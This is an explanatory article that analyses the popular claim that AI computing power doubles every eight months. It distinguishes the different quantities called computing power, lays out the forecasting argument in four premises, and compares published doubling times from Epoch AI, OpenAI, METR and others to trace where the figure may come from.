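# The claim that computing power doubles every eight months, as a basis for forecasting AI

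## What the claim says and the argument built on it

The claim that computing power doubles every eight months or so is a rule of thumb about the hardware behind artificial intelligence (AI). It resembles Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but with a much shorter interval. People usually repeat it to support a forecast. The argument is that computing power grows this fast and AI systems get better when they have more of it, so AI will soon translate (or do some other job) as well as people do.

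A 2026 New York Times article by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, uses the same reasoning with a slightly different number. They report that the world has about 20 million AI chips and that this figure should double roughly every nine months, to about 200 million by the end of 2028. They attribute the building boom to a belief that AI takes on harder tasks as it gets more data and computing power. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that if this pattern holds for another year or two, AI will be able to do huge amounts of white-collar work.

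Other speakers give other intervals and disagree about what doubles. Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, usually says six months. At his company's Build conference, according to CRN's *Microsoft Build 2024* (2024), he compared Moore's law with "these things" that double every six months. At its Ignite conference he spoke of "performance", and Computer Weekly's *Microsoft Ignite* used "capabilities" in the headline. In *Bangalore AI Tour Keynote*, Nadella (2025) said "capacity". According to Windows Central, he applied the six months to the performance of Microsoft's AI models and credited training, inference and system design together. These claims differ, because a company can double its capacity by buying twice as many chips without improving any model. The Turkish daily Dünya also blurs this difference in *Yapay zekânın gücü 7 ayda ikiye katlanıyor* ("AI's power doubles in 7 months"),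 an article about the capacity of the world's AI chips.

### Five quantities under one name

The basic unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Total work is measured in FLOP and speed in FLOP per second. "Computing power" can mean either, and it can mean the speed of one chip or of millions.

A single chip's speed depends on how many digits it carries in each number, so a comparison between chips has to use the same number format. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, uses 16-bit numbers. Single-chip speed is the quantity closest to Moore's law and to what most people picture when they hear that computers are getting faster.

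Training compute, by contrast, is the total number of operations that a developer uses to train one model. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, measured it in petaflop/s-days in a 2018 analysis quoted by AI Impacts, a forecasting research group. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second kept up for a day, or roughly 10^20 operations. OpenAI compared the unit to the kilowatt-hour, which also multiplies a rate by a time. It tried to estimate the operations actually performed rather than the hardware's theoretical peak. Henshall (2023), in *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*, gives about 700,000 operations for the Perceptron Mark I, an artificial neural network of 1957, and an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps statistics on the AI industry, puts the later model Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26, some 24 times GPT-4.

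Computing capacity is the combined speed of a set of chips, such as those in one data centre. Chips differ in speed, so researchers convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to one H100, a chip that Nvidia released in 2022. In the dataset behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, 113,277 of Nvidia's older A100 chips count as 35,717 H100-equivalents, a little under a third each, and one AMD MI300X counts as about 1.3. The leading AI supercomputer in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 AI chips and $7 billion of hardware, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). Its successor, Colossus 2, has an estimated capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026.

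The claim may also refer to the total computing power of all the AI chips in the world. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that total in January.

The last measure is the computing power a dollar buys, which is a chip's speed divided by its inflation-adjusted price. A laboratory can expand its capacity faster than this figure improves only by spending more on hardware each year.

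These quantities can grow at very different speeds because some of them are products of others. Training compute is roughly the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the length of the run, times the share of that speed the developer uses. A developer who trains on twice as many chips, each 1.4 times as fast, for 1.5 times as long, uses 4.2 times the training compute. This is why Epoch AI can report that the training compute of leading language models doubles every 5.2 months, while the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys doubles every 1.7 years.

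Two other trends have doubling times close to eight months but do not measure computing power. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, measured the money spent on training. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled human's working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) gives the time horizon's doubling time as roughly seven months, and three to four months more recently. Quoting the METR figure as growth in computing power assumes the argument's conclusion, because the extra computing power is supposed to be what lets models complete longer tasks.

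### Training and inference, stock and additions, effective compute

Training compute is the computing power used while a model learns from data, and inference compute is the power used to run the finished model, including any long reasoning before it answers. New chips can be used for either, and Satariano and colleagues report that inference increasingly drives the need for new data centres.

The stock of computing capacity is everything available at a given date, while additions are what chipmakers sell in one quarter or one year. The two can grow at different rates. Epoch AI has published doubling times for both under almost the same title. Its figure for the stock is seven months, while *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports the figure for quarterly sales.

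Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. An algorithm is more efficient if it needs less compute to reach the same result. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* found that matching the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, later took 44 times less compute than it had originally. On that one task, a training run of the same size therefore had 44 times the effective compute.

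### What a doubling time implies

A doubling time is the time a steadily growing quantity takes to double. If it is T months, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year and 2^(60/T) in five years. The doubling time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so a quantity that grows by a factor of 2.5 a year doubles about every nine months (12 / 1.32).

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
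|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5× | about 205,000× |
| 5.2 months | 5.0× | about 3,000× |
| 8 months | 2.8× | about 181× |
| 9 months | 2.5× | about 102× |
| 24 months | 1.4× | about 5.7× |

The top row is OpenAI's 2018 estimate for the largest training runs and the bottom row is Moore's law; after five years they differ by a factor of about 36,000. Even a one-month difference in doubling time matters. A forecaster who assumes eight months instead of nine predicts nearly 1.8 times as much computing power after five years, and one who assumes 5.2 months predicts 16 times as much as one who assumes eight.

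Nobody knows these rates exactly, and the uncertainty compounds along with the growth. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the growth of training compute is 4 to 6 times a year, which means a doubling time of 4.6 to 6 months. Over five years, training compute would grow about 1,000 times at the low end of that range and about 7,800 times at the high end.

If a quantity is the product of two others that double every T₁ and T₂ months, its own doubling time T satisfies 1/T = 1/T₁ + 1/T₂. Suppose the number of chips in a company's data centres doubles every 12 months and the speed of a typical chip doubles every 24. Then 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8, and the company's computing capacity doubles every eight months. Most of the growth in this invented example comes from buying more chips, which is why an eight-month doubling does not contradict Moore's law.

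### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the forecast runs like this:

1. Some quantity of computing power has doubled every eight months.
2. It will go on doing so.
3. More computing power makes AI systems better, at a rate that one can predict.
4. The gain reaches the task in question, such as translation.

Therefore AI will master the task by a given date.

To get a date, a forecaster needs two amounts: the computing power in use today, C₀, and the amount needed to do the task, C\*. The wait in months is then T × log₂(C\*/C₀). Suppose good enough translation takes 100 times today's amount. That is 6.6 doublings, which take about 53 months at eight months each, 60 months at nine, and more than 13 years at Moore's pace. If the true requirement is 1,000 times today's amount, the eight-month forecast moves back by 27 months. If no amount would be enough because data or a better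 method is missing, the formula gives no date. Premises 1 and 2 supply T, but C\* has to come from premises 3 and 4, and the eight-month claim contains no information about it.

The argument works only if the quantity that doubles in premise 1 is the same quantity that improves AI in premise 3. This requirement is easy to miss when both are called "computing power". Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, gave Satariano and colleagues two reasons for the spending on data centres: new abilities emerge at larger scale, and companies want to bring AI to hundreds of millions or billions of people. Chips bought only to serve more users would raise the world's computing capacity without improving the quality of each translation.

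### What kind of evidence bears on each premise

Researchers check premise 1 by counting. Some estimate the operations behind individual models. Others add up chip sales, using financial reports and analysts' estimates because, as The Decoder notes, companies often do not disclose exact sales. A count also needs to state what it covers and over what period. For Nvidia's chips alone since 2019, Epoch AI finds growth of about 2.3 times a year, a doubling time of ten months. Its seven-month figure covers all major designers since 2022. Someone could quote either figure in good faith as the growth rate of AI chips.

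No past record, however long, establishes that the doubling will continue. To assess premise 2, we need evidence about what drives the trend and what might stop it, such as investment plans, sites under construction, electricity supply and the output of chip factories. Satariano and colleagues write that public opposition and trouble with financing or with chip and component manufacturing could slow the build-out. Past changes of pace are also relevant, and there was a large one recently. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions of capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

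To test premise 3, a developer trains a series of models with different amounts of compute and measures the loss of each, which is its average prediction error on text it has not seen (lower is better). The developer then fits a scaling law, a formula that relates loss to a model's size, data or training compute. The main test of the formula is whether it accurately predicts the loss of a much larger model before anyone has trained it. Because loss doesn't show what a model can do, researchers also compare scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score per model.

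Older, less precise evidence comes from image classification, where researchers quickly found that more computing power reliably improved performance, according to *AI and Compute*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET. But forecasting a date requires knowing how much performance improves, which this finding doesn't establish. Henshall argues that progress is predictable from compute, data and algorithms together. If so, a trend in compute alone supports a forecast only while data and algorithms keep pace, and the useful evidence is that which separates the contributions of all three.

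Premise 4 requires a definition of mastering translation and a measure that tracks it. One survey of AI experts, described by the translation industry news site Slator, set a modest target. It asked when machines would translate about as well as a person fluent in both languages but unskilled as a translator. A professional standard would be harder to meet, so the same curve would presumably give a later date. Translation quality is also difficult to measure. Salim Roukos, one of the inventors of BLEU, a widely used automatic score for translations, told Communications of the ACM that it is "not very good at the level of a sentence".

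The company Translated instead uses Time to Edit, the number of seconds per word that a professional needs to correct a machine translation. Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* sets the target at one second, about what top professionals spend checking a colleague's translation that needs no changes. The Next Web (2023) reported that the figure was two seconds and that the company expected to reach one in around five years. Translated hypothesizes that the trend has been so straight because each further step takes exponentially more resources, and the company has supplied them. In this explanation, computing power doubles every two years.

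## Where the figure of eight months comes from

The two-year doubling in Translated's explanation is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He revised the interval to two years in 1975. Popular accounts often merge the two statements. ZME Science, for instance, dates Moore's two-year prediction to 1965.

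An interval of 18 months is also widely used. The World Economic Forum's *How the future of computing can make or break the AI revolution* (2019) gives a range of 18 months to two years. Over ten years, chips would improve by a factor of about 100 at the faster pace and 32 at the slower one. Both intervals are much longer than eight months, and neither is specific to AI.

### OpenAI's 3.4 months

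A much faster rate for AI became popular after May 2018, when OpenAI published an analysis of the computing power used in the largest training runs. It covered 15 well-known results, from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two programs that learned board games by playing against themselves. OpenAI picked results that had used a lot of compute for their time and whose developers had published enough detail to estimate it.

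OpenAI made the estimates in two ways. When a paper described its model fully, OpenAI counted the additions and multiplications for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples and the number of passes through the data. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed and the length of the run, and usually assumed that the developers had achieved a third of the peak. AlexNet's developers trained it on two graphics chips for five to six days. Counting the operations gives 0.0054 petaflop/s-days for that run, and the second method gives 0.0058. OpenAI aimed to be correct only to within a factor of two or three, an error that matters little in a trend that spans more than five orders of magnitude.

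Training compute grew more than 300,000 times from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, and the line that best fitted the 15 results doubled every 3.4 months. A factor of 300,000 is about 18 doublings, which take 62 months at that pace. Doubling every eight months would have produced growth of only about 200 times in that time, so the eight-month figure can't be a misremembered version of OpenAI's 3.4 months.

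OpenAI also changed its wording after publication. AI Impacts quotes an earlier version, in which training compute doubled every 3.5 months, while Moore's law, doubling every 18 months, would have yielded only 12-fold growth. (The chart's caption gave the fitted value as 3.43 months.) The later version gives 3.4 months for AI and two years for Moore's law, which would have yielded only 7-fold growth. Training compute grew 300,000-fold in both versions, but the contrast with ordinary chips became nearly twice as large because OpenAI switched to the slower version of Moore's law.

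Two of the 15 results were translation systems. OpenAI estimated that Seq2Seq, from 2014, used about 0.09 petaflop/s-days and that Google's later neural machine translation system used 79, nearly 900 times as much. The second estimate is rough because OpenAI scaled it up from data on a research model to allow for the production system's much larger dataset. OpenAI had reason to think the right scaling factor lay between 10 and 100, and used the geometric mean, about 32.

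OpenAI put *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) in a separate list of important results that needed only modest compute. The paper introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Like Seq2Seq, the Transformer was tested on translation, and it took about as much compute (0.089 petaflop/s-days). OpenAI left the list out of the fit, so the 3.4-month figure describes the projects that used the most compute in that period, which did not include one of the most important advances in machine translation.

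OpenAI wrote that the relevant number was the compute used to train one model, not the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre. Few retellings kept that distinction. In 2019 Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical report, stated, as quoted by ZME Science: "Post-2012, compute has been doubling every 3.4 months." ZME Science itself wrote of "AI computational power". The blogger Orban went further and described a 300,000-fold increase in the power of the infrastructure available for AI, which is close to the reading that OpenAI had ruled out.

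CryptoSlate's *AI growth outpaces Moore's Law, soaring beyond traditional limits* also omits the end date, saying that AI's computational power has doubled every 3.4 months "since 2012". It reports that AI has advanced about 100,000-fold within a decade. These claims are inconsistent, since doubling every 3.4 months for ten years gives a factor of about 40 billion. Growth of 100,000-fold in a decade corresponds to a doubling time of about seven months.

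Later work with more data also found a slower pace than OpenAI's. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated that training compute had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s and about every 20 months before 2010. In *Post 8*, a blog post that recommends the paper, miangoaren makes the same change from training compute to computing capacity, writing that "computing capacity doubles every 6 months", which is the slogan with a different number.

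### Published figures of about eight months

The best-known eight-month figure concerns how much computing power a task needs. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy at predicting text halved about every eight months as methods improved (8.4 months in its preferred statistical model).

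This estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues first gave a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. Their conference version gives a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months, which is much wider despite the lower confidence level. If the requirement halves every 2 months, it falls by a factor of 64 each year; if it halves every 22 months, it falls by a factor of about 1.5. They also cite an earlier study of image recognition, by two of the same authors, in which the requirement halved every nine months.

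In New Scientist, Chris Stokel-Walker brought the result to a wider public and compared it with Moore's law. Stokel-Walker wrote in the opening sentence that the computing power needed for a given score halves in eight months, and that chips improve much more slowly. This is accurate, but it puts "eight months", "computing power" and "chips" in one sentence, and a hurried reader could easily conclude that computing power doubles every eight months. Epoch AI, where most of the paper's authors worked, also compared the result with Moore's law in its own summary.

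Cottier and Rahman, also in 2024, found that training costs double every eight months. Without the word "costs", the title of their article would be a claim about computing power.

Another eight-month figure appears in Stanford's AI Index for 2025. According to Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026), Stanford estimates that the datasets used to train large language models double in size about every eight months, while training compute doubles every five months and the electrical power for training doubles every year. Measured in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads, the datasets grew from roughly 2 billion for the original Transformer to about 15 trillion for a major model of 2024. Those endpoints alone would imply a doubling every six and a half months, so the eight-month figure presumably comes from a fit to many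 models. Space War notes that all three rates describe inputs, and warns against reading them as rates of improvement in what models can do.

Another eight-month figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. Like METR's time horizon, this measures performance rather than computing power.

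Published doubling times for hardware lie on either side of eight months. In 2025 Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers had grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2019, which Epoch AI publishes as a doubling about every nine months. According to the newsletter Superintelligence, the number of chips in a leading system and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. At that rate each doubles in just under 18 months, and their product doubles in just under nine. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, has called AI's progress closer to "Moore's Law squared", according to CryptoSlate. Taken literally, with the 18-month version of Moore's law, that phrase also means a doubling every nine months.

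The doubling time is shorter for the world as a whole. In *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, Luke Emberson puts growth at 3.3 times a year since 2022, a figure Epoch AI published in January 2026. Someone who had seen both hardware figures might well say "eight months or so", which would be roughly correct for the supply of computing power.

### How retellings changed what was doubling

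The clearest documented misreading of the 2024 efficiency result came within weeks. Ethan Mollick, a business professor with a widely read newsletter on AI, wrote that the best current estimates "show capabilities doubling every 5 to 14 months". That range is the confidence interval from the efficiency paper. Marcus, in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, objected that the study did not show capabilities improving, only that models needed fewer resources to reach a given level of performance. Michaelsen's blog post of 22 April 2024, *The current best estimates of the rate of improvement*, opens with Mollick's sentence, even though Marcus had already objected to it.

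Marcus is right about what the paper measured. Suppose a developer needs 1,000 chips to train a model of a certain quality. By the paper's central estimate, 500 chips would be enough eight months later. If the developer still uses all 1,000, the new model should be better, but the paper's estimate doesn't measure how much better, and "twice as capable" has no agreed meaning. Mollick also made the uncertainty range for a single rate look like a range of observed rates.

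A second misreading could mistake a halving of the compute needed for a doubling of the compute available. This is an even smaller change to the original claim, because Ho and colleagues themselves express the result as a doubling time for "effective compute". A developer with 1,000 chips can now do what once took 2,000, so its effective compute has doubled even though it has the same number of chips. Dropping the word "effective" produces the slogan. There is no known published example of exactly this mistake, so it remains a plausible guess about the slogan's origin.

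Other retellings went wrong in different ways. Basic Tutorials, a German technology site, reported that computing efficiency had improved significantly "over the last eight months", mistaking an average rate over 11 years for a recent event. MIT News, in a short notice of the New Scientist article, said it was about how rapidly language models are improving. That is a smaller change, but it shifts the subject from the computing power needed for a result to the quality of the models.

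The same thing happened to METR's finding that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles about every seven months. Semafor's *Large language models improving exponentially, report finds* (2025) began by saying that language models' "abilities are doubling every seven months", and compared this with Moore's law, which it described as chips doubling in power roughly every two years. Semafor was summarising Zorpette's *Large Language Models Are Improving Exponentially*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Zorpette used task length in his own projection that, if the pace continues until 2030, models will be able to complete in hours a task that takes a person a month of 167 working hours.

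A doubling of task length is a narrower finding than a doubling of ability. A model that can finish a two-hour job when its predecessor could finish only a one-hour job isn't obviously twice as able, and the result may not carry over to other kinds of work. In an interview on the METR study, IEEE Spectrum raised the finding that models did worse on tasks with higher "messiness" scores. Another difficulty is that Semafor compared task length with chip power as if they were the same quantity growing at different rates. Readers who remember only that comparison will probably think it was about computing power.

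### The New York Times forecast

A figure in this range now reaches the general public through the forecast that Satariano and colleagues published in August 2026 and credited to Epoch AI. They report a tenfold increase from 20 million chips in the 28 months to the end of 2028. Doubling every nine months would produce nearly ninefold growth over that period, which is close to the reported increase. Doubling every eight months would produce about 230 million chips, and every seven months 320 million.

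The forecast continues the recent pace of growth. It puts the world's stock in March 2024 at about 2.4 million H100-equivalents. If the figure of 20 million for August 2026 is in the same unit, the stock doubled about every nine and a half months between those dates.

However, the 200 million figure refers to chips in one passage and to H100-equivalents in a later one. When chips get faster, the number of H100-equivalents grows more quickly than the number of chips, so the two can't have the same doubling time for long. The figure probably means H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI's capacity figures use that unit.

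The article also contains much slower and slightly slower rates for other things that people might call computing power. Peter DeSantis of Amazon told the reporters that his company had doubled its computing capacity since 2022, which is a doubling in roughly four years, and would double it again by next year. Amazon runs a very large ordinary cloud business, and he was presumably counting all of it. Chinese companies, on Epoch AI's estimates, went from roughly 244,000 H100-equivalents at the beginning of 2024 to 1.16 million at the end of 2025, a doubling about every 11 months. (Those estimates leave out smuggled chips and computing that the companies use abroad.)

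### Which source fits best

The first source of the claim is unknown. Brief searches in English, German, French and Spanish, and in writing on translation, found no study showing that computing power itself doubles every eight months, but they were too limited to rule one out. In its 2023 report on Translated's forecast, The Next Web listed computing power, linguistic data and algorithmic efficiency as the three things that progress in machine translation requires, but it did not say that computing power doubles every eight months.

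The table ranks the candidates from best fit to worst. The order is a judgement, and the top three are close.

| Candidate | What it measures | Interval | What a speaker would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Compute needed for a fixed result (halving) | 8 months | Turn a falling need into a growing supply |
| Cottier and Rahman | Cost of training compute | 8 months | Leave out "costs" |
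| Epoch AI and Emberson | Leading supercomputers; world AI capacity | 9 and 7 months | Round the number |
| Stanford's AI Index 2025 | Size of training datasets | 8 months | Replace data with computing power |
| UK AISI | Length of cybersecurity tasks | 8 months | Replace performance with computing power |
| METR | Length of tasks | 7 months | Replace performance with computing power and adjust the number |

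Sources that give exactly eight months rank above those that measure the right quantity because people seem to remember the number and reconstruct the rest. OpenAI's 3.4 months, METR's seven and Mollick's "5 to 14" were all repeated accurately or nearly so, while the quantity being measured changed from one writer to the next. Ho and colleagues rank above Cottier and Rahman because New Scientist presented the Ho result as a race against computer chips, which would help a reader to misremember it as a fact about hardware. For a speaker in late 2026 who has been following data-centre news, the hardware figures may well be the more likely source.

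The accuracy of the claim depends on where the figure comes from. If it is a rounded version of the hardware figures, it fairly describes how fast the supply of AI computing power has been growing. If it comes from Cottier and Rahman, it understates the growth of training compute, because each dollar also buys more computing every year.

A speaker who has misremembered Ho and colleagues makes a less obvious mistake, treating a halving every eight months in the compute needed for a given ability as a doubling in the compute available. The wait for that ability depends on the ratio of compute needed to compute available, and either change halves the ratio. The forecast therefore gives the right date if the actual supply of compute stays constant. But supply is growing too, so the forecast date is too late. If the forecaster also adds an allowance for improving methods, the same progress is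 counted twice.

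## How fast computing power has grown, quantity by quantity

Premise 1 of the forecast is that some quantity of computing power has doubled every eight months. Researchers have measured most of the quantities this could refer to. Their doubling times range from about five months for the computing power used in the largest training runs to more than two years for the speed of a single chip. The doubling times closest to eight months are for measures of the supply of AI hardware.

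### How researchers estimate training compute

Researchers still estimate training compute in the two ways that OpenAI did in 2018, from a model's design or from its hardware. For language models, the design method needs only a short formula. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The formula therefore gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, and Epoch AI lists the model at 3.1 × 10^23.

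The leading companies no longer publish those two numbers, so for their models an outsider has to start from the hardware. Suppose a company is known to have used 100,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 16-bit operations per second. If the outsider knows only that the run lasted 60 to 120 days and achieved 30% to 45% of peak speed, the total could be anything from 1.6 × 10^26 to 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP. That threefold range equals about eight months of growth on the trend.

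Many recent models have no estimate of training compute. Epoch AI's table of 428 notable models ends in September 2025. Its latest Gemini model from Google is from February 2024, and its latest closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic are from February 2025. In a 2026 summary, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. The published trend up to late 2026 therefore rests mainly on models released by mid-2025. If the largest training run had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026, but nobody outside the companies can check this. A newer model also doesn't necessarily use more compute. OpenAI appears to have trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

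### Growth of training compute since 2010

Sevilla and colleagues found that AI models' compute doubled every 20 months until around 2010 and every six months after that. They also found a group of very large models, beginning in late 2015, whose compute grew more slowly than the other models' did.

In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many estimates. It counted a model as notable if a paper about it had more than 1,000 citations, or if the model set a record on a recognised benchmark, was historically important or was widely used. The training compute of these models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year from 2010 to May 2024 (90% confidence interval 3.7 to 4.6), doubling every 5.9 months. The slogan's rate, 2.8 times a year, is far below that interval. Epoch AI's later regression on the 428 models gives a factor of 4.7 a year (4.3 to 5.2), although its summary of the same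 data gives 4.4.

Growth over a short stretch is much harder to measure. For models published after February 2022, the 2024 analysis found that training compute grew 4.4 times a year, but the interval ran from 1.5 to 11.8. That means a doubling time of anywhere from 3.4 to 20 months, so two years of data were not enough to distinguish OpenAI's old rate from the pace before 2010. The range is so wide because models published at about the same time differ enormously in training compute. On 26 September 2016, for example, one group of researchers published a small language model that had taken 7.5 × 10^15 FLOP to train, and Google published its neural machine translation system, which had taken nearly 900,000 times as much. In the regression on 428 models, publication date explains only 60% of the variation in the logarithm of training compute.

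The largest models matter most for forecasts of what AI will be able to do. Epoch AI looked separately at models that ranked in the top ten for training compute when they came out. Their compute grew by a factor of 5.3 a year over the whole period, but growth slowed to a factor of 4.2 (3.6 to 4.9) a year after about 2018. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that researchers could scale up quickly at first because early experiments were small compared with the hardware they already owned, but that beyond roughly 10^22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. It warns that both the date of the slowdown and the growth rates depend on how one fits the trend line.

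Between June 2017 and May 2024, the compute of notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year, doubling every 3.7 months, which is almost OpenAI's rate. They were catching up from a low starting point, and their growth slowed to about five times a year (3.1 to 7.3) once the largest of them had become the largest AI models of any kind, around the middle of 2020. Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard has the same central figure for the period since 2020 and puts the total increase for the top five models at about 10,000-fold.

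### What the choice of endpoints does

Choosing the right two real training runs gives a doubling time of eight months. AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, used about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP by OpenAI's count. Grok 4, from July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 3,100 times as much. That is 11.6 doublings in just under 93 months, or one every 8.0 months.

Starting from GPT-3 gives a shorter doubling time of 5.8 months. Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, which is 10.7 doublings in 61 months. By OpenAI's count, the compute record did not quite double in the 31 months between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, so the eight-month result averages a long period of slow growth with the rapid growth that followed.

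AlphaGo Zero is also an awkward starting point because most of its compute went into simulating games of Go to produce training data. Epoch AI left it and its sibling AlphaGo Master out of the 2024 analysis of the largest models. Including them lowers growth after 2018 from 4.2 times a year to 3.3, a doubling every seven months. The low end of the interval is then 2.8 times a year, a doubling about every eight months, so the eight-month claim is just about defensible for training compute if both programs are included.

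Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at only 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, nearly 250 times less than OpenAI's count, presumably because it no longer includes the simulated games. From that figure to Grok 4, training compute doubled every 4.7 months. But at that figure AlphaGo Zero would not have held the record for training compute in 2017. The record-holder on Epoch AI's list was Google's 2016 translation system, at 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is close to OpenAI's estimate of 79 petaflop/s-days. The record doubled every 6.5 months if measured from the day Google published that system, or every 5.7 months if measured from October 2017, when the system still held the record.

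Uncertainty about Grok 4's training compute changes the result less than the choice of starting point. The doubling time since GPT-3 is 6.4 months if Grok 4 used half the estimated compute, and 5.3 months if it used twice the estimate. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time was much too short as a forecast. At that rate, growth from AlphaGo Zero would have led to a training run of about 2.6 × 10^31 FLOP by July 2025, roughly 50,000 times the size of Grok 4's.

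In 2024 Epoch AI made a similar check on its own rates. Starting from GPT-3 and growing four to five times a year, the largest model should have used 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and 4 to 8 × 10^25 when Google released Gemini Ultra that December. Epoch AI's estimates for the two models are about 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25. Epoch AI had already used both models to find the growth rate, so this agreement is weaker evidence than a true forecast would be. With only the data available before GPT-3, it would have chosen a rate between about three and seven times a year. The predictions from the two ends of that range differ by a factor of nearly nine by March 2023, though GPT-4 falls between them.

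The eight-month rule does worse on the same test. It predicts about 6 × 10^24 FLOP for GPT-4's release date, a little over a quarter of the estimate, and about 6 × 10^25 FLOP for Grok 4's, an eighth of the estimate. The rule therefore underestimates training compute, and its error grows with time.

### Single chips and what a dollar buys

Individual chips improve much more slowly. Rahman's doubling time of 2.3 years for 16-bit speed means growth of about 35% a year, and *Compute Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario about the near future of AI, extrapolates Epoch AI's trend at that rate. Pilz and colleagues cite a slightly higher 38% a year (28% to 48%), and 28% for calculations with 32-bit numbers. At 35% a year, a new chip is about 22% faster than one from eight months earlier, so the claim of an eight-month doubling doesn't hold for the speed of individual chips.

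The computing power that a dollar buys has risen faster than that in recent years. Epoch AI measures this by dividing the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them. The result therefore depends on which chips people buy as well as on which are for sale. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia's GB300 offered about 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100 and accounted for more than half of the spending.

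Since 2023, average performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year in constant dollars. At that rate, the computing power a buyer could purchase each year on a constant budget would double every 20 months. But the growth has been uneven. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, a dollar bought hardly more performance in the middle of 2024 than at the start of 2023, then about twice as much once Nvidia's Blackwell generation (which includes the GB300) made up most new spending. Because the three years of data contain only one such jump, the trend could look quite different after the next one.

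### Leading supercomputers and the largest data centre

Pilz and colleagues collected data on 501 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. To qualify, a system had to use chips suitable for AI, be on a single campus and have at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. They added up the advertised peak speeds of the chips in each system, then fitted a trend to the 57 well-documented systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they started up. They found that performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 2.7, which means it doubled every 8.4 to 9.5 months.

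That interval is narrow for a dataset that covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It reflects how closely the known systems follow a trend line and doesn't account for large systems missing from the dataset. Coverage is better for the systems that matter most for training, since the dataset includes about half of those used for the 25 largest training runs.

The performance of the leading AI supercomputers owned by companies grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, doubling every 8.4 months, which is very close to the claimed eight. The leading systems owned by governments and universities grew by a factor of 1.9 a year and took about 13 months to double. Companies' share of total AI supercomputer performance also rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, so their growth rate is a better guide to where the field is going.

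Comparing two record-holders would be misleading here too. The leading system in 2019 was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, with 27,648 chips. In March 2025, Colossus had over 50 times Summit's performance, which implies a doubling only every 13 months or so. But Summit and several other machines from 2017 and 2018 were far above the later trend, so starting from Summit makes growth look slower. Pilz and colleagues don't know whether those machines really were the largest until 2021 or whether their data have gaps.

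The largest training runs grew four to five times a year, while the leading machines grew 2.5 times a year. Training runs grew faster partly because developers trained for longer. Another reason is probably that developers started with much less than the best hardware, because scientists used early leading machines such as Summit mainly for other research. An AI company could therefore move from a modest cluster to one of the largest in the world, and its training runs would grow faster than the leading machines did. A company can make that move only once, and training runs cannot outgrow the machines indefinitely.

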